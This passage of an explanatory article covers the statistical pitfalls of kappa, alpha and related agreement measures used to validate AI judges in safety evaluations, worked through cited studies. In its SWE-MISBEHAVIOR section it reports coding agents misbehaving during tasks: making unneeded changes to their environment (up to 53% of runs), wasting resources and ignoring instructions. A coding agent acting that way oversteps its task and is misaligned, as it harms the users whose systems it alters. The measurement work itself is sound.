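# Pitfalls of chance-corrected agreement statistics in AI safety evaluations

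## How agreement is corrected for chance

Chance-corrected agreement statistics measure how much two or more raters agree when labeling the same items, beyond the agreement expected if their labels were unrelated. The best known are Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. These statistics were first used in psychology and in content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other texts, and later in medicine and linguistics. AI safety researchers now use them particularly to defend judgments that something an AI system wrote or did was harmful.

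Such a judgment needs a rater, a person or AI model that assigns a label or score to an item. The item may be one reply, a whole conversation, or the transcript of an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps). Human raters are slow and expensive, and an evaluation can produce many thousands of items, so evaluators ask people to label a small sample and leave the rest to an AI judge, a language model that rates another system's outputs. The evaluators treat the human labels, called reference labels, as correct, and they justify trusting the judge on the remaining items by its agreement with those labels.

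Two papers from May 2026 use kappa to compare AI judges with people. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, six people each judged whether each of 30 model replies was an instance of a given violation. The AI judge and the people agreed on 86.7% of 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76, and the paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, compared two AI judges with three people on a balanced sample of 80 examples. Kappa between judges and people was 0.708 for the models' reasoning and 0.741 for their final replies, higher than the 0.623 and 0.683 among the people themselves. The paper takes this as support for using the judges as a "reliable proxy for human safety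 judgments". Whether kappa supports such a conclusion depends on the inputs used to calculate it.

### A hundred transcripts and two raters

Suppose two raters read the same 100 agent transcripts and flag those in which the agent broke a safety rule.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Rater A does not flag | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

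Raw agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same label: (48 + 48) / 100 = 0.96. Chance agreement is the agreement to expect from two raters whose labels have nothing to do with each other but who flag as often as these two do. Each flags half the transcripts. Unrelated labels would therefore coincide on a flag for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and on no flag for another 0.25, which makes 0.50 in all. Kappa divides the agreement found beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

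kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected if the raters' labels were unrelated, and a negative value means less than that. This expected agreement is called chance agreement, though the term doesn't imply that either rater guessed. It is one half with two equally common labels and one third with three, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa with three. Chance agreement also rises as one label comes to dominate, so kappa can be low even when the raters agree on almost every item.

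Real checks can produce figures very close to those in this table. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested how language models answer harmful questions when they can consult retrieved documents. People labeled 100 examples and agreed with the AI judge on 95 to 96% of them, for a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92, which implies chance agreement of about 0.50. The judge decided only whether an answer to a harmful question was accurate. Three separate safety classifiers decided whether answers were unsafe, and the kappa does not measure their reliability.

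The table can also be used to measure one rater against the other. Suppose rater A is an AI judge and rater B is a person whose labels serve as the reference. Prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to the category of interest, is then 50 in 100. The judge's sensitivity, the share of true violations that it flags, is 48 / 50 = 0.96. Its specificity, the share of true non-violations that it leaves unflagged, is also 48 / 50 = 0.96. Unlike kappa, which treats the two raters alike, sensitivity and specificity assume that B is right, and the 100 pairs of labels can't show whether that is true.

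### Pi, Fleiss's kappa and alpha

Kappa has several relatives, and most of them differ in how they set the baseline. Scott's pi, which is five years older, pools the two raters' labels before working out chance agreement. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, set the two formulas side by side. If the raters flag shares p1 and p2 of the items, chance agreement is

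- for kappa, p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2);
- for pi, p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of p1 and p2.

The two results are identical when both raters flag equally often, as in the table. Otherwise, pi is lower.

According to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, kappa's baseline describes the two specific people who did the rating, while pi's describes arbitrary raters drawn from a common pool. They therefore recommend pi or alpha when a small sample labeled by several raters is used to establish the reliability of labels on a large body of items that only one rater will label. Most safety evaluations are in that position. Kappa can be reasonable when the single rater is one fixed AI judge, because the evaluators will use only that judge, but the question is then how the judge behaves rather than whether the rubric gives reproducible labels.

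Fleiss's kappa extends the comparison to any fixed number of raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters flag a transcript, one pair in three agrees, and the item scores 0.33. The average over items is the raw agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from the pooled labels of all raters, so the coefficient generalizes pi despite its name, as Artstein and Poesio point out. It suits unordered labels and a complete set of ratings. Some researchers instead average Cohen's kappa over all pairs of raters. This is easy to do, but Artstein and Poesio consider it the poorer practice.

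Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels that different raters gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the data, whichever items they came from. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For scores on an interval scale, it is the squared difference, so a 2 against a 5 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it includes a small correction for sample size. On the 100 transcripts, alpha is 0.92, the same as the other statistics. With unordered labels and many items, alpha and pi are nearly equal.

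In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Fourteen of their twenty labels are 0, so labels assigned at random in the same proportions would match on more than half the items on average. Alpha is therefore only 0.095, despite raw agreement of 60%.

The choice of distance function can matter as much as the choice of coefficient. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five observers rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha for the same labels was 0.76 when they treated the scale as ordered and 0.48 when they treated its points as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were one step apart and the ordered version counts those as small.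 Unweighted kappa counts a near miss as heavily as a large error. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of psychologically informed refusals by language models, gives this as part of the reason its AI judges and people agreed well on two yes-or-no criteria but less well on two scored from 1 to 5. Alpha is hard to interpret when the distance function isn't reported, and so is kappa on a five-point scale when the weighting isn't reported.

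### When one rater is stricter

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual statistic for numerical scores. It splits the variance of the ratings into a part that comes from differences between items and a part that counts as error:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

No explicit chance term appears. Error plays that role, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing which item a score belongs to is no help in predicting it. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as the direct analogue of this quantity for labels, and alpha with squared distances for two raters is the same thing as the oldest form of the ICC, apart from the correction for sample size. (Generalizability theory carries the split further, to several sources of error at once.)

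Analysts must decide what counts as error. Suppose rater A scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for harmfulness, and rater B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. B is one point stricter on every reply, but the order of the replies and the gaps between them are the same. The ordinary correlation between the raters is 1, because it doesn't count a constant difference as error. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, is also 1 for the same reason. It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.

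Krippendorff's alpha is lower. The squared distance between the two scores is 1 for every reply, so observed disagreement is 1. The average squared distance between any two of the eight scores is 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1 / 3.43 = 0.71, and it falls short of 1 only because one rater is stricter by a constant amount. The ICC depends on whether the gap between raters counts as error. The item variance is 1.67, the variance between the raters' averages is 0.50, and there is no residual variance. Counting the gap as error gives 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77, and leaving it out gives 1.00. Both versions appear in published work as "the ICC".

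The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. In both columns below, two raters disagree on 20 of 100 transcripts. In the left column, each rater flags some transcripts that the other doesn't. In the right column, rater A flags every transcript that rater B flags, plus 20 more.

| | Disagreement in both directions | One rater stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 40 | 40 |
| Only A flags | 10 | 20 |
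| Only B flags | 10 | 0 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Pi | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Pi and alpha count the one-sided disagreements in full. Kappa discounts them slightly, because raters who flag at different rates have lower chance agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious defect because, on their account, kappa is lower when raters use the labels equally often, and systematic disagreement inflates it. Artstein and Poesio find the complaint overstated, since raw agreement and chance agreement come from the same labels, so one cannot freely change chance agreement while holding raw agreement fixed. They also note that the gap between the coefficients is usually small and shrinks as raters are added. Here it is 0.02. A more practical worry is that readers cannot tell from any of the three coefficients which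 column the data came from.

That matters because AI judges and people do differ in strictness. On a five-point scale, the AI judge in *PsychoSafe* scored psychological grounding higher than both human raters did, by an average of 0.56 points over one and 0.94 over the other. *PsychoSafe* suggests that the people may have compared each reply with psychological theory in general, while the judge considered what was possible given the user's short query. A constant gap doesn't change how replies rank, but a gap of this size can decide the outcome if a developer requires an average score of 4 before release. Each rater's average score, or the share of items each rater flags, is easy to report beside the coefficient and makes the difference visible.

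### Verbal bands and cut-offs

Landis and Koch provide the most common scale for judging whether a kappa of 0.71 is good. They call agreement poor below 0, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered the bands to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. For the 149 patients from Winnipeg, the neurologists agreed 43% of the time, and kappa works out at about 0.21. The labels are still used, but the caveat has largely been forgotten. *EUDAIMONIA* cites them to call its 0.71 substantial.

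Content analysts use a stricter rule from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Data are reliable above 0.80, allow tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and are suspect below 0.67. By that rule, 0.71 is barely usable. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, traced the 0.80 threshold to a remark that, in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower. Safety evaluators seldom compute such correlations. Krippendorff later called 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

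Both sets of numbers are conventions with no derivation behind them. Reidsma and Carletta give a reason to doubt that any single threshold would work. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels in different ways, and trained a classifier on the result. Random errors did little harm even at low kappa, because they contained no pattern for the classifier to learn. When the simulated rater overused one label, the classifier learned the bias, and its measured accuracy came out too high because the test labels contained the same bias. When the underlying relationship was weak, this could happen at a kappa above 0.8. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* makes the more general point that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used.

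Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether a coefficient meets a cut-off. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff report an alpha of 0.76 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81, which includes the 0.80 cut-off. Even the kappa of 0.92 from the 100 transcripts has an interval from about 0.84 to nearly 1.

### Agreeing, repeating and being right

Evaluators often use one figure to judge whether raters agree with each other, whether a rater gives the same ratings when it repeats the task, and whether a rater is right. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, Krippendorff calls these properties replicability, stability and accuracy.

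Stability is the weakest evidence. An evaluator measures it by giving the same rater the same items twice and comparing the labels. A judge that flags every transcript is perfectly stable, but its labels are useless because they don't distinguish between transcripts.

Replicability is stronger, because different raters working from the same written instructions expose ambiguities in the instructions as well as individual lapses. This holds only if the raters work independently. Krippendorff warns that close acquaintance between raters, undocumented training and settling doubtful cases by discussion all raise the coefficient without making the labels more reproducible. Hayes and Krippendorff add that the items should be a random sample, or nearly one, of the material whose reliability is in question. A sample that researchers balance by design does not meet this condition. *Chain of Risk*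 uses such a sample, with 80 examples that cover reasoning and final replies across a taxonomy of failures.

Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard. Safety evaluations need accuracy, but usually no such standard exists. Krippendorff remarks that if one did, coders would have little left to code.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three versions of one AI judge, which differed only in their prompt, to sort model responses by the kind of behavior they showed. Kappa averaged 0.747 between versions, but it was 0.564 between the pipeline's final labels and those of a person who labeled 105 responses. The paper states that agreement among prompt variants does not measure agreement with a human. It is closer to a measure of stability, because all three versions share any misreadings the model has. The pipeline matched 35 of the 38 responses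 that the person labeled as compliance and 18 of 21 refusals, but only 5 of 27 in a category called safe help. The 22 mismatches in that category made up two thirds of all disagreements. Because only one person labeled the responses, the study cannot show whether the judge or the person misapplied the category.

Agreement between raters sets an upper limit on their average accuracy but almost no lower limit. When two raters give different yes-or-no labels, one of them must be wrong, so raters who disagree on 4 items in 100 are right on at most 98 on average. Errors that both raters make, however, don't reduce agreement. In the example of 100 transcripts, suppose that 12 of the 48 that neither rater flagged contain a violation, buried in a long tool log that both raters skimmed. Suppose also that all 48 joint flags are correct and the four disputed flags are mistakes. Each rater then caught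 48 of the 60 violations, a sensitivity of 0.80, but kappa is still 0.92.

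## Rare violations and low kappa: a benchmark of coding agents

Kappa can be high when two raters make the same mistakes, and close to zero when they give the same label to almost every item. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found such near-zero values in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* when they checked the AI judges for a benchmark of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands to do programming tasks.

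The benchmark, from October 2026, contains 7,427 small tasks built from 115 software repositories. A task might ask the agent to complete one function, delete one file or run one test, and the benchmark measures what the agent did beyond that or failed to do. Of its 11 categories of misbehavior, four concern code, such as invalid syntax or changes to lines the agent should have left alone. Four concern files the agent created, updated, deleted or read (or didn't read) contrary to the task. Two concern the computer system, and the last is failure to do the task at all.

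Do and colleagues detect seven of the categories largely with ordinary programs, which compare the files before and after the run. In the remaining four, someone has to read the log of the agent's actions, and they use an AI judge:

- File Read: the agent did not read every file that the task depends on, or read files beyond those.
- Instruction Following: the agent did not do what the user asked.
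- Environment Integrity: the agent made unnecessary changes to its working environment, for example by installing packages.
- Resource Exhaustion: the agent wasted computing resources, for example by rerunning a test that had already passed.

To choose a judge, they had three people with experience in AI research independently label 200 agent transcripts in these four categories. They used the majority label as the reference label and compared three language models' labels with it. Each cell below gives raw agreement, then kappa.

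| AI judge | File Read | Instruction Following | Environment Integrity | Resource Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Gemini had the highest average agreement and became the benchmark's judge. Its kappa is 0.85 for File Read and −0.02 for Resource Exhaustion, although its raw agreement in those two categories differs by only three percentage points.

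Do and colleagues don't report the number of violations in each category, but one can work out most of them. On Environment Integrity, Gemini and the human raters disagreed on 15 of the 200 transcripts. With a kappa of −0.01, one side must have flagged a single transcript and the other 14 different ones, and Claude's figures fit only if the human raters flagged the single one. The same method gives three violations for Resource Exhaustion. Gemini flagged none of these four violations, but it flagged 14 other transcripts for Environment Integrity and 10 others for Resource Exhaustion.

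The File Read labels are much less lopsided. The less common label applied to 29 transcripts, and Gemini matched 23 or 24 of them. Kappa is the same whichever label counts as the violation, so it is unclear from the figures whether those 29 transcripts were the ones with violations or the ones without. For Instruction Following, the less common label applied to between 28 and 50 transcripts.

Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero values largely to what they call the prevalence paradox. Agents seldom alter system settings or run out of time while completing a function, so most transcripts contain no violation in these categories. Chance agreement is then close to 1, and a few disagreements on the rare violations are enough to "mechanically deflate" kappa. Do and colleagues also read the judges' reasoning and found disagreements concentrated in runs with very long logs. In the main text,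 they describe the judges' agreement with people as strong on File Read, Environment Integrity and Resource Exhaustion.

The arithmetic is right. For Gemini on Environment Integrity, chance agreement is 0.926 and raw agreement is 0.925. But only one of the 15 disagreements was on a rare violation. In the other 14, the judge flagged a transcript that the people had not. Differences in the instructions may explain some such flags for Resource Exhaustion. The people had to label ambiguous cases as non-violations, while the judge's prompt has no such rule and lists excessive computation "relative to task complexity" as an example of a violation.

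Even fewer labels can determine the coefficient. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (May 2026) asked six AI judges yes-or-no questions about a model's replies, including whether the reply was a refusal. One set held 300 replies to requests for decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. They translated each reply from English into five languages and used alpha to measure whether a judge gave the same label in all six languages. The model hardly ever refused these requests, so nearly every label was "no". Gemini-2.5-Flash's labels matched 99.88% of the time, for an alpha of 0.86, while those of Cohere's Command-A matched 99.89% of the time, for an alpha of 0.00.

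A single "yes" among 1,800 labels would produce Command-A's figures. Seven would produce Gemini's, if it labeled one reply a refusal in all six languages and another in just one. If so, the whole difference between Command-A's alpha of 0.00 and Gemini's 0.86 comes from one reply. GPT-4o-mini, another of the judges, gave the same label every time, so its alpha is undefined. The formula divides by expected disagreement, which is zero when all labels are the same.

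### Why kappa falls with prevalence

Suppose that two raters have the same sensitivity, Se, and the same specificity, Sp. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on a transcript doesn't make the other's more likely. Prevalence is π. Each rater flags a true violation with probability Se and a non-violation with probability 1 − Sp. The gap between those probabilities is

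J = Se + Sp − 1

J is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a rater whose flags have nothing to do with the truth. The share of items that each rater flags is

q = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

and the share that both flag is

π × Se² + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)²

If the labels were unrelated, the raters would both flag a share q². The actual share is larger by π(1 − π)J². Joint non-flags exceed their chance level by the same amount, so raw agreement is above chance agreement by 2π(1 − π)J². Kappa divides this excess by 1 minus chance agreement, which is 2q(1 − q) when both raters flag a share q, so

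kappa = π(1 − π)J² / [q(1 − q)]

The table shows this for raters whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. In the last column, a reference label that is always correct replaces one rater.

| Prevalence | Share flagged | Raw agreement, two raters | Kappa, two raters | Kappa, one rater and a correct reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
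| 10% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Raw agreement does not move. Two such raters agree on any item if both are right (0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), whether or not it is a violation. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* reaches the same result with a more general model, in which raw agreement depends only on the raters' accuracy and the number of categories. (If sensitivity and specificity differ, raw agreement does change with prevalence.)

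Kappa falls when violations are rare because one rater's flags then do little to predict the other's. Among 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain violations, each rater flags nine of the 10 violations and 99 of the 990 harmless transcripts, so only one flag in 12 is correct. Both raters flag about 18 of the same transcripts, and 10 of those are harmless ones that both happened to misjudge. Learning that one rater flagged a transcript raises the probability that the other did too from 11% to 17%. If 500 of the 1,000 transcripts contained violations, that probability would rise from 50% to 82%.

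Agreement with a correct reference label is higher because only one of the two raters makes errors. Raw agreement is 0.90 at every prevalence, and

kappa = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

Evaluators often compare a judge's kappa with people to the kappa of those people with one another. At a prevalence of 5%, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.43 against a perfect reference label and 0.25 against one person who is as fallible as the judge. Do and colleagues used the majority label of three people, which removes some individual errors, so the expected kappa is between 0.25 and 0.43.

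Kappa can be high even at low prevalence if raters raise few false alarms. At a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, the kappa between two raters increases from 0.07 to 0.42 when specificity increases from 0.9 to 0.99, and to 0.81 when specificity reaches 0.999. Specificity matters this much because there are so many harmless items that raters can flag by mistake. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, also cites psychiatric research that found large kappas for very rare traits.

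### Kappa as a share of variance

In this formula, kappa is the share of the variance in labels that comes from real differences between items. With flags coded as 1 and non-flags as 0, the variance of one rater's labels is q(1 − q), the denominator. The numerator, π(1 − π)J², is the variance across items in the probability of a flag, which is 0.9 for a violation and 0.1 for a harmless transcript. Kappa is therefore an intraclass correlation, as Guggenmoos-Holzmann notes for repeated yes-or-no ratings.

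In the example, the variance due to error is 0.09 at every prevalence, because the raters misjudge one transcript in 10 whether or not it contains a violation. The variance due to real differences is 0.16 when half the transcripts are violations, 0.030 when 5% are, and 0.006 when 1% are. Kappa therefore falls as violations become rarer, even though the raters are as accurate as before, because the variance due to real differences shrinks while the variance due to error stays the same.

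Kappa is a share of variance, not of items, so a kappa of 0.25 doesn't mean that the raters knew the answer for a quarter of the transcripts and guessed the rest. Guggenmoos-Holzmann shows that this interpretation works only if raters flag at the same rate when they are unsure as when they are sure. In one example, a pathologist assessed 70 prostate biopsies for cancer three times each. Kappa was 0.79, but in a model that estimated the guessing rate from the data, the estimated share of biopsies that the pathologist classified consistently, without guessing, was 0.65. That estimate was uncertain, with a standard error of 0.20.

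The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which may not hold when the items are long agent transcripts. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (Thompson and Walter, 1988) discusses how strongly kappa depends on prevalence and cautions that paired measurements may share errors. If both raters overlook the same command because the log is long, kappa will be higher than the formula predicts, even though neither rater is more accurate.

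The other assumption is that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Guggenmoos-Holzmann describes raters who settle unclear cases according to what they expect to find. When the condition is rare, their sensitivity falls and their specificity rises. She suggests that this could partly explain why doctors' exercise tests for heart disease appeared more sensitive and less specific in groups where the disease was more common. Similarly, someone who has read 150 clean transcripts in a row may well judge the next doubtful one differently from someone who has just seen 75 violations. The table is therefore best read as a calculation of the effect of prevalence alone.

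### One flag in a hundred

Kappa is also unstable when violations are rare. Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts. Both flag one particular transcript, each flags two that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 95. Raw agreement is 0.96, as in the balanced example that gave a kappa of 0.92. Each rater flags three transcripts, so chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.31.

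Suppose instead that the raters had no flags in common. Each rater still flags three transcripts, and raw agreement is 0.94, but kappa is −0.03. If they had shared two of their three flags, kappa would be 0.66. With three flags each, kappa can take only four values (−0.03, 0.31, 0.66 and 1.00), so one more shared flag can move it from what Landis and Koch call poor to fair, or from fair to substantial. In the balanced example, losing one shared flag in the same way lowers kappa only from 0.92 to 0.88.

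Readers should be able to see this from a confidence interval. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomized individuals or whole communities. The evaluators' raw agreement was 0.842 and their kappa was 0.042, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value of kappa. Do and colleagues give no intervals for their kappas of −0.01 and −0.02, so a reader could easily mistake them for precise estimates of no agreement beyond chance.

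### Paradox or accurate report

Feinstein and Cicchetti gave the pattern its name in a 1990 paper, *High agreement but low kappa*. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, restate the problem with worked examples. In one, two raters agree on 85 of 100 items with each label about equally common, and kappa is 0.70. In another, they again agree on 85, but 80 of those are joint "yes" labels and only five are joint "no" labels. Kappa is 0.32. When they agree on 90 items and all 90 are "yes", kappa is −0.05. (Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox is the behavior that Hayes and Krippendorff complain of, a higher kappa for raters who use the labels at different rates.)

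This can be called a paradox because people expect an agreement statistic to rise with agreement. A researcher who sees two raters match on 90 of 100 items will not readily believe that they agree less often than they would by chance. Zec and colleagues likewise consider the kappas from their clinical trials misleading and the raw agreement plausible, and they recommend a replacement coefficient. The complaint was common enough in medicine for de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) to title an article *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*.

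Vach replied in a 2005 article, *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*, that the low value is correct. Rare cases are hard to tell apart from common ones, and kappa measures how well the raters did this in the population they were given. Vach and Gerke (2023) restate the position in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* and call the problems with kappa exaggerated. They argue that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as raw agreement, because the same raw agreement can be impressive or worthless. If two raters each give label A to 90% of the items, they can disagree on at most 20%, so raw agreement of 80% is the worst possible result.

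The clinical trials support Vach more than they support Zec and colleagues. One evaluator found four trials that had randomized communities, another found none, and the third found six. Anyone who needed a list of such trials would have received a very different one from each evaluator. A kappa near zero fairly describes this failure of the ratings, while the raw agreement of 72% conceals it. Zec and colleagues even remark that, on a related question about trial design, the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognize the less common designs.

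Vishnubhotla and colleagues interpret high raw agreement with low alpha in two ways. Their methods section warns that prevalence can deflate alpha even when judges often agree, and offers raw agreement as a way to tell inconsistent judges from an artifact of the statistic. Their discussion of results treats high raw agreement with a near-zero alpha as agreement "without meaningful reliability". Which description is right depends on the case. For Command-A, a single stray "yes" produced the near-zero alpha, which is too little evidence to judge reliability either way. But the six judges also had an alpha of −0.04, with raw agreement of 74%, on whether the English replies to the same requests were safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of these replies unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice, and most of the other judges disagreed. This is a substantial disagreement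 about what safety means, and a correction for prevalence should not hide it.

### Does a low kappa excuse the judge?

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human raters on 99.5% of transcripts for Environment Integrity and 98.5% for Resource Exhaustion, more often than any of the three real judges did. Its kappa would have been 0. The raw agreement that Do and colleagues call strong is therefore no evidence that Gemini can detect these violations.

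Vach and Gerke's point about worst possible results applies here. The human raters flagged one transcript for Environment Integrity and Gemini flagged 14, so the two could disagree on at most 15, and they disagreed on all of them. Given how often each side flagged, 92.5% was the lowest possible raw agreement. The same is true of the 93.5% for Resource Exhaustion.

Kappa works as intended on File Read. A judge that always gave the more common label would have matched the human labels on 85.5% of transcripts. Claude and DeepSeek did no better, at 85.0%, and their kappas are near zero (0.08 and −0.01). Gemini did much better, with a kappa of 0.85. An evaluator who looked only at raw agreement might have thought all three judges acceptable.

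Do and colleagues are still right that kappa was unlikely to be high for Environment Integrity. Even if Gemini had caught the one violation, its 14 false alarms would have kept kappa at 0.12. Kappa also fails to distinguish between judges that behave very differently. On Resource Exhaustion, DeepSeek flagged 105 transcripts and caught two of the three violations. Gemini flagged 10 and Claude flagged one, and neither caught any. Their kappas are 0.01, −0.02 and −0.01, respectively. A team that planned to check every flagged transcript by hand would care a great deal about these differences between the judges.

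A kappa near zero is therefore not enough to tell whether the judge is good or bad, because the sample has too few violations to estimate the judge's sensitivity well. A judge that catches nine violations in 10 will miss a single violation one time in 10, so missing the only Environment Integrity violation is compatible with an excellent judge as well as a useless one. The three missed cases of Resource Exhaustion are a little more informative. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.63 would miss all three about 5% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.9 would do so once in a thousand. The sample gives a decent estimate of specificity, about 0.93 for Environment Integrity and 0.95 for Resource Exhaustion, if the human labels are right.

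False alarms on 7% of harmless transcripts cast more doubt on the benchmark's low violation rates than on its high ones. One of its headline findings is that agents compromised their environment in up to 53% of runs. That figure comes from OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, running Gemini-2.5-Flash on tasks that involve executing or testing code. False alarms at the 7% rate could not produce it unless the judge does far worse on those tasks than on the validation sample. But 18 of the 30 rates of environment compromise in the main results are below 7%, and false alarms could account for most or all of a rate that low. When Do and colleagues gave another agent framework, smolagents, a combination of written guidelines and special tools, selected for each task to reduce misbehavior, its rate went from 6.5% to 7.4%. The validation data are not enough to determine whether the agents behaved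 any differently.

Labeling more randomly chosen transcripts would take a lot of work. Estimating a sensitivity of about 0.9 to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 35 true violations. If one transcript in 200 contains an environment violation, people would have to read about 7,000 transcripts to find that many, nearly as many as the benchmark has tasks. Evaluators can instead deliberately add violations to the sample, but kappa would then measure agreement on that altered sample rather than on transcripts with the usual rate of violations.

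## Alternatives to kappa when one label dominates

Researchers who check AI judges disagree about whether kappa is suitable when one label dominates. Some choose it because they expect this imbalance, and others drop it for the same reason.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) used kappa to test how well AI judges assess replies to users with psychosis. They rewrote 16 published case descriptions as first-person messages and collected a reply to each from four language models. They then asked seven yes-or-no questions about every reply, such as whether it validated the user's delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Two people independently answered all 448 questions, with a kappa of 0.80, then discussed their disagreements to settle the reference labels. Clinicians had advised on the questions,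 but neither rater had clinical training. Kappa between the AI judges and the reference labels was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual questions, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Reese and colleagues expected the judges to answer "no" more often than "yes", and they preferred kappa to the F1 score because kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". F1 counts the items that both the judge and the reference label flag:

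F1 = 2 × joint flags / (judge's flags + reference flags)

Kappa does have an advantage over F1, because a judge that answers "yes" every time has a kappa of 0 but an F1 of 0.67 if half the correct answers are "yes". However, kappa still falls as one label becomes rare. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and the reference labels are always correct, lowering the prevalence of "yes" from 50% to 5% lowers kappa from 0.80 to 0.43 and F1 from 0.90 to 0.47.

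A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to recognize because it is more abstract. That is plausible, but a shortage of "yes" answers among the 64 replies would also lower kappa, and the two causes can't be distinguished from kappa alone.

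Pooling questions can instead inflate kappa. Suppose that two raters answer at random, but both say "yes" 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another. Kappa is 0 on each question. In the pooled data, each rater says "yes" half the time and they agree on 82% of the answers, so kappa is 0.64. The raters get credit for knowing which question usually gets a "yes". *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a survey of 24 papers on AI judges, recommends reporting the average of the per-question kappas beside the pooled one.

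### PABAK and AC1

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (September 2026), Zhao, Wang and Chen study AI judges that compare two answers and tend to favor the one with citations, regardless of quality. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed this bias but also made the judges declare ties between answers of different quality. Zhao and colleagues had two people label the pairs to establish which ones really differed. For these labels, they report raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because, they write, kappa "is known to collapse on prevalence-skewed agreement".

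PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two labels:

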